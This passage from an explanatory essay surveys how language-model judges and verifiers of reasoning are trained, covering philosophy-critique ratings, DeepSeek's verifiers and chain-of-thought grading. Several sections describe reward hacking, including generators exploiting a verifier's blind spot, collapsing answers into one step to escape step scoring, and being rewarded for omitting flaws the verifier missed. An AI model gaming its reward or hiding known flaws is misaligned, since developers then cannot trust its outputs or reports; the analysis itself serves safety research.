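$$q_k \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \ln p_k.$$

For $\mu = 7$ and a width $\sigma$ of 1, the target puts about 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and 5% each on 5 and 9. The penalty is therefore small for answering 6 and large for answering 0. If the loss used only the average digit, a model could match a mid-scale rating by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale.

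The researchers chose ratings over gold traces because LMCA contains few written comments, and writing out model reasoning for every critique would take experts much longer than rating it. This choice limits what the examples specify. A critique is a move in a debate, so its rating is rather like a step label for that debate, but for the judge it is outcome supervision, because the training data contain the expert's verdict and none of the thinking behind it. A judge could learn to give the bad Aunt Dahlia critique a 0 by detecting that premise 1 only reports a belief, or by giving short critiques low ratings. Goldberg's formulas likewise reproduced clinicians' verdicts without their reasoning.

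The training clearly improved the judge. Its ranking error on held-out critiques fell on all five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets. On average this closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Those runs went through the training set three times. On one of the five divisions, the researchers also tried twelve passes and tested the judge on Mandarin translations:

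| Test critiques | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The twelve-pass judge was trained on only 262 critiques. That seems too few to teach a model to evaluate philosophy from scratch, so the researchers reasonably conclude that the model already had much of the ability and the training brought it out.

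Most of the improvement was in scoring bad critiques. One test set included 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by language models and 42 by people. Before training, the judge gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. Cooper and colleagues had used other language models to select some of the model-written critiques, choosing ones that judges rated highly or disagreed about.

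The fall to zero may overstate the judge's improvement, because the loss discourages extreme scores. With $\sigma = 1$, the target for a perfect critique averages about 8.5 out of 9, or 0.94, and a larger $\sigma$ would push it below 0.9. A judge could therefore stop giving high scores to bad critiques by giving fewer high scores overall. The ranking error is better evidence of improvement, since lowering every score by the same amount would leave it unchanged.

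To check whether the judge was relying on style, the researchers had the test critiques reworded. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, and its ratings of the reworded critiques stayed very close to its ratings of the originals. On the Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model on two of the five divisions after three passes. The longer training may fix this, but the researchers tried it on only one division.

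These tests make it unlikely that the judge only memorised wording. They are weaker evidence that it follows the arguments, because many cues remain after rewriting and translation. A long critique with a worked example will usually still be long and have an example in Mandarin. Balanced pairs would be a harder test. For example, the researchers could keep the critique that says premise 1 is at fault and change the premise to "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, as Aunt Dahlia believes". The critique would now be right, and a judge that follows the argument should give it a higher score.

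### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and each of the others for 20%.

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked by hand. No one has to know the right answer to find an inconsistency, which makes this one of the few automatic checks in philosophy. But a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong, and a model could satisfy the constraint above by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

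DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where the model interacts with copies of itself. The questions have agreed answers, and the best models score close to 100%. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. Random guessing would score 0. LMCA has an estimated ceiling of 85 and the other two tests have a ceiling of 100, so the highest score a model could be expected to get is $0.6 \times 85 + 0.4 \times 100 = 91$. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

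This progress is relevant to Recchia's question of whether skills carry over from mathematics. Extended "thinking" is long reasoning that developers train mostly on mathematics and code. In the 2025 tests, models judged critiques about as well with it as without it. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it and Claude Opus 4.1 slightly better. Cooper and colleagues suspected that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to philosophy. But newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones, so some general ability seems to help.

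The index measures how well models judge arguments but doesn't test how well they produce them. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a test in which one model writes a new critique and a second model rates it after seeing the human ratings of earlier critiques of the same position. This would cover the first part of Dai's account, proposing arguments, but the scores would depend on how well the second model judges.

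### Counterexamples and repairs

In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald tested both abilities together. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a language model looked for a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds. In another, three different models took turns at random for 50 rounds.

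Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus itself, acting as judge, accepted 60%. Comparing each person's verdict with Opus's gives 300 pairs:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

If the human ratings are correct, Opus accepted 47% of the bad counterexamples (soundness errors) and rejected 12.5% of the good ones (completeness errors). Its rejections were fairly reliable, but when it accepted a counterexample, a person agreed less than half the time. The untrained Qwen judge also accepted too many bad critiques.

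The people didn't agree closely with each other either. Cohen's kappa for pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance. Opus's agreement with the majority verdict was 0.42. Everyone accepted that a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy poker is a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun". But they split over whether a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again", is a counterexample to defining *accuse* as roughly "to say someone did something wrong". Three thought the definition misclassified this case, one thought it handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

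Agreement was probably lower than for LMCA, though the two studies measured it differently. The LMCA raters had a long rubric, and some discussed their differences for hours. The tasks also differ, since accepting a counterexample requires judging a particular case, such as whether the mother is accusing her child. The LMCA raters also found it hard to agree when a critique depended on an intuition about a case.

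Repeated revision improved the definitions only a little. In the 50-round runs, they grew from an average of 11 words to 95, while their accuracy, as judged by Opus, rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. The models had to revise the definition after every counterexample, including the bad ones, which meant that many revisions addressed problems that didn't exist. Some revisions also undid earlier ones. In Opus's definitions of *expert*, the requirement that an expert understand principles was added and removed about four times in ten rounds.

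Philosophers have improved their definitions of concepts such as causation over decades by much the same method, and Drucker and Mahowald ask why the models didn't. One possible answer, based on Dai's hidden state, is that people who have watched many definitions fail change what they look for, and the models may not have. Giving the models the full record of earlier counterexamples and repairs made no difference. Opus produced valid counterexamples 35% of the time with the record and 36% without it. But Drucker and Mahowald didn't test people over similarly short periods, so philosophers given ten quick rounds might do no better.

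## Training a reasoner against a learned standard

In the counterexample game, the judge's verdicts didn't change the models that played. A developer could instead use a judge's scores as a reward, so that a generator becomes more likely to write whatever the judge rates highly. This would build Dai's search for highly rated arguments into the training. However, as the generator changes, its traces look less like the ones that experts labelled, and the judge may score the new ones inaccurately.

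Suppose a generator writes three kinds of proof. 10% are correct, and the verifier scores them 0.9. Another 89.9% have ordinary flaws, and it scores them 0.1. The remaining 0.1% have an unusual flaw that the verifier always misses, and it scores them 1. As a simple model of training, multiply the share of each kind by its score in every round, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 100%:

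| Rounds of training | Correct proofs | Ordinary flaws | Missed flaw | Verifier's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.90 |
| 44 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 1.00 |

The training works very well for ten rounds. After 100 rounds almost every proof is wrong, but the verifier's average score has risen the whole time, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the failure. The labels probably wouldn't have prevented this, because a random sample of 370 of the original proofs has a 69% chance of containing none with the flaw that the verifier misses.

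The generator earns more reward without getting better at what its developers wanted to reward, which researchers call reward hacking. In real training, unlike in the table, a generator may never find a flaw that gets a perfect score. Developers also often penalise it for moving too far from the model it started as, which slows reward hacking.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since labels from models may not be good enough and labelling by people doesn't scale. Finally, according to the paper, a learned process reward model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes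 more computation and complicates the whole process.

The last reason applies to any learned verifier, and DeepSeek also avoided learned verifiers of final answers on reasoning tasks. A program checked the answers to math problems and ran tests on code. R1-Zero, a version trained without example traces, was rewarded only for passing these checks and, with equal weight, for correct formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

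DeepSeek's researchers add that their failure doesn't rule out process reward models, which they say are good at ranking finished responses. It makes sense that ranking would work better than training against the model, because choosing among a few responses gives a generator little chance to exploit the verifier. If a verifier picks from eight of the original proofs in the table, the chance that any of them has the flaw it misses is less than 1%.

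DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests, where a program can't check the response. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. This is like stopping at round 10 in the table, though a developer needs a measure of quality other than the learned reward to know when to stop.

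### Changing how step scores add up

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps process reward models and attributes the hacking mainly to the usual practice of adding up the scores of later steps. Suppose a sound proof has four steps that each score 0.9, for a total of 3.6. A flawed proof with one step at 0.05 and nine harmless ones at 0.9 gets 8.15, so padding a bad proof with easy steps earns a higher reward than writing a good one. If the reward depends on the lowest score instead, the sound proof gets 0.9 and the padded one gets 0.05.

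In a write-up of the same project, Cheng, Li and colleagues compare three rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 49.3% with step scores (measured before the hacking began), 48.3% with checked final answers and 53.3% with both. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable for 500 steps. The team's training records, *Logs of PURE*, show that more answers didn't always help. When the team trained on 8,000 problems, the average over five tests was 48.3% with 80 known answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000.

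A few known answers can help because a flaw that the verifier misses will often make the final answer wrong. The generator then loses some reward whenever it uses the flaw on a problem with a known answer. This remedy isn't available for moral arguments.

The records also include a stranger kind of hacking, in which the generator changed how its answers were divided into steps. People who label steps choose those divisions, but a generator can change them during training. The training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other attempts, to decide whether it is good or bad. One way of computing the baseline favoured answers with fewer steps, and the generator ended up writing each answer as a single, extremely long step. The verifier could then give only one score to the whole solution, so process supervision no longer assessed the reasoning step by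 step.

### A verifier for whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek trained a generator against a learned verifier after all. Many theorems have no final answer for a program to check, so DeepSeek couldn't use R1's rewards for them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often judge invalid proofs to be valid.

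They collected 17,503 problems requiring proofs from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof that was sound overall but had minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0.

Each score covers a whole proof, so nobody had to define a step. But the rubric still has to specify how much a proof must contain. A proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result. This rule is reasonable for a student competition, but most research papers would fail it.

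The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds, and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, as long as it follows the required format. As with 16/64, the verifier can get the right result for the wrong reason, and this reward doesn't penalize that. For example, if a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero and an expert gives it 0, a verifier that instead objects to a valid line elsewhere and also gives the proof 0 gets the full reward.

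Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses as well. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict whether the flaws an analysis identifies exist and justify the score it gives. They then trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But those ratings also came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the rise could be reward hacking. If the ratings are right, the extra training improved the verifier's stated reasons, but its scores for proofs were only as accurate as before.

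### Rewarding a generator for admitting flaws

The trained verifier then supplied the reward for a generator. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest assessment part of the reward. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the generator gives its own proof $s'$, and $m$ is the rating of the generator's self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

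$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

With $m = 1$, this gives the following rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score: 0 | Generator's own score: 0.5 | Generator's own score: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A generator does best to admit when its proof is hopeless, but it can do even better by finding a flaw and fixing it before it finishes the proof. This is a clever way to teach self-criticism, and a similar method might work for other kinds of argument.

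The last row shows a limit of the formula. Suppose the generator finds a fatal flaw that the verifier has missed. If it reports the flaw and gives itself 0, its reward is at most 0.76. If it omits the flaw and gives itself 1, its reward can reach 1.00. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is honest only where the verifier is right.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

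As the generator improves, it writes proofs with subtler flaws, and the verifier needs new labels to keep up. Balcan and colleagues recommend having the expert label what comes up while the learner does the checking. Shao and colleagues began in a similar way, giving experts several of the verifier's analyses of each new proof so that they could review the reported flaws instead of searching from scratch. Later they automated the review:

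1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that holds up, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

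Repeated analysis finds flaws that a single analysis would miss. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, at least one out of 64 will find it 96% of the time. But if each analysis of a correct proof has the same chance of reporting an imaginary flaw, 64 analyses will also produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time. Without the meta-verifier, the method would reject nearly every correct proof.

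The meta-verifier reviews only the flaws that some analysis has reported. If a single analysis has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it 94% of the time. The proof then gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label that such proofs are correct. More analyses help only if the verifier sometimes detects the flaw, since copies of one model miss the same kinds of flaws.

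This method replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that, when checked, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. This is a fair test if the experts search each proof for errors themselves. Experts who only review the reported flaws would miss the same errors as the meta-verifier.

### How the proofs held up

Mathematicians also graded the best proofs the finished system wrote for three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and part of another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

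These scores took a lot of checking. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In each round, it then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs. If it also analysed each new proof 64 times, that added 32,768 analyses a round. It ran for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

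A search like this also gives a flawed proof many chances to get past the verifier, so the human grades are the most important evidence in the study. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and where the system failed, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof. On these problems, then, the verifier's approval was still some evidence that a proof was correct, even after a lot of optimisation against it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only 24 problems, all from competitions similar to the sources of the training problems.

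The paper's comparison of DeepSeek's model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is less convincing. DeepSeek's model scored highest in every category, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. A generator trained to score well with that verifier has an advantage over models trained without it, even if all their proofs are equally good.

A developer could use the judge trained on Cooper's ratings of critiques as a reward in the same way. The meta-verifier might work here too, because experts can often say whether a stated objection is accurate. For example, when Claude Opus 4 said that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs contains a moral claim, a rater could have marked that as false. But the mathematicians who graded the competition proofs applied a standard that most of their colleagues share. To check whether a generator had begun to exploit the judge of critiques,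 the developer would have to consult the raters again.

### Problems too hard for the labellers

The mathematicians could still grade everything the system wrote. When problems are too hard for the available labellers, a developer can either have them label the problems as best they can and accept many mistakes, or break the problems into easier parts that they can label well. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared the two approaches.

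He and colleagues started with 42,274 hard mathematical problems with correct solutions. They had GPT-4o-mini use the steps of each solution to split the problem into two or three easier ones. In a small sample, solutions to the full problems averaged 13 steps, and solutions to the easier ones averaged about 6. To imitate unreliable labellers, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct solutions with ones that reached a wrong answer. They then trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to imitate the solutions, and tested it on five sets of hard problems.

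Training on the full problems gave better results on all five tests, even with far more mistakes in the solutions. When 90% of the solutions to full problems were wrong, the model still scored about 11 percentage points higher on MATH than when it was trained on the easier parts with 10% wrong. Across the error rates tried on the full problems, MATH scores varied by only 4.6 points. On one test, training on a set with every solution wrong even gave a better score than training on a set with 10% wrong.

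A solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of good steps, so He and colleagues also measured the share of bad steps. They counted a step as bad if it was illogical or irrelevant, but not if it merely used a wrong number from an earlier step. This share affected how well training worked. About 90% of the solutions from both GPT-4o-mini and Command-R had wrong answers, but Command-R's had more bad steps. Training on Command-R's solutions led to a MATH score 12 points lower than training on GPT-4o-mini's, and also lower than training on the easier parts.

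The result is useful for anyone collecting gold traces on hard problems, but it shows only that a weak model can learn from a stronger one's failures. GPT-4o, which wrote the wrong solutions to the full problems, is much stronger than the small model that learned from them. When a developer needs labels on problems beyond any expert, the learner may already be better than its teachers, and the experiment didn't test that case.

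The finding is also about traces that a model imitates, while a verifier learns from verdicts. A failed 13-step solution may contain 11 good steps worth copying. A wrong score, such as a 1 for an invalid proof, has no correct part to learn from. If 90% of the scores were wrong, the verifier would learn to prefer bad proofs.

On most of the tests, training on solutions to both the full problems and their parts worked better than training on solutions to the full problems alone. On MATH, the best mixture had wrong answers for 50% of the full problems and 10% of the parts. Adding the parts also helped more than training twice as long on the full problems or adding reworded versions of them. An expert who can't reliably solve a hard problem may therefore still contribute by solving parts of it. In philosophy, experts might rate individual objections to a theory that nobody can assess as a whole,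 as the raters of critiques already do.

Systems that write their own problems and labels face the same difficulty. In their survey of training data, Li and colleagues note that these labels can become less accurate as the problems get harder. They argue that these systems still depend on some way of deciding which of their work counts as correct, such as running the code or taking a majority vote among their own answers. A majority vote is much weaker, because it selects the wrong answer when a model usually makes the same mistake.

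A model can produce mathematics faster than people can check it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that was not yet public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If one mathematician needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years.

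Lean removes most of this work where a formal proof exists, though someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. A generator trained against Lean also has no learned verifier to exploit. For the other manuscripts, readers have to trust a model's judgement or do the checking themselves. The same is true of all arguments in ethics or strategy, which a model could produce just as quickly.

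### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

Reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought before their final response. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Grading it could teach a model to write thoughts that score well, and people who read those thoughts to see what the model is doing would then learn less from them. Someone who wants to teach a way of thinking would face this risk if they graded the chain of thought, which looks like the natural text to grade.

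This is hard to enforce in practice. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of how graders accidentally scored chains of thought in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI had presented evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis.

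When training R1, DeepSeek graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but checked both the reasoning and the summary for harmful content. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, because the model had tended to mix English and Chinese. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests a compromise. Its verifier grades the finished proof and the model's self-assessment, so the reward doesn't depend on how the model's earlier thinking reads. Leaving that thinking ungraded seems to matter little in mathematics, but it matters more where good judgement depends on noticing things. A polished answer to the Himalayan dilemma might mention Alex's symptoms and leave out the ten other facts that the model considered and rightly dismissed. A grader that sees only the answer can't distinguish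 this model from one that happened to mention the symptoms and never considered the other facts. The developer can ask for the dismissed facts in the answer, but the model may then learn to list facts that it never considered.
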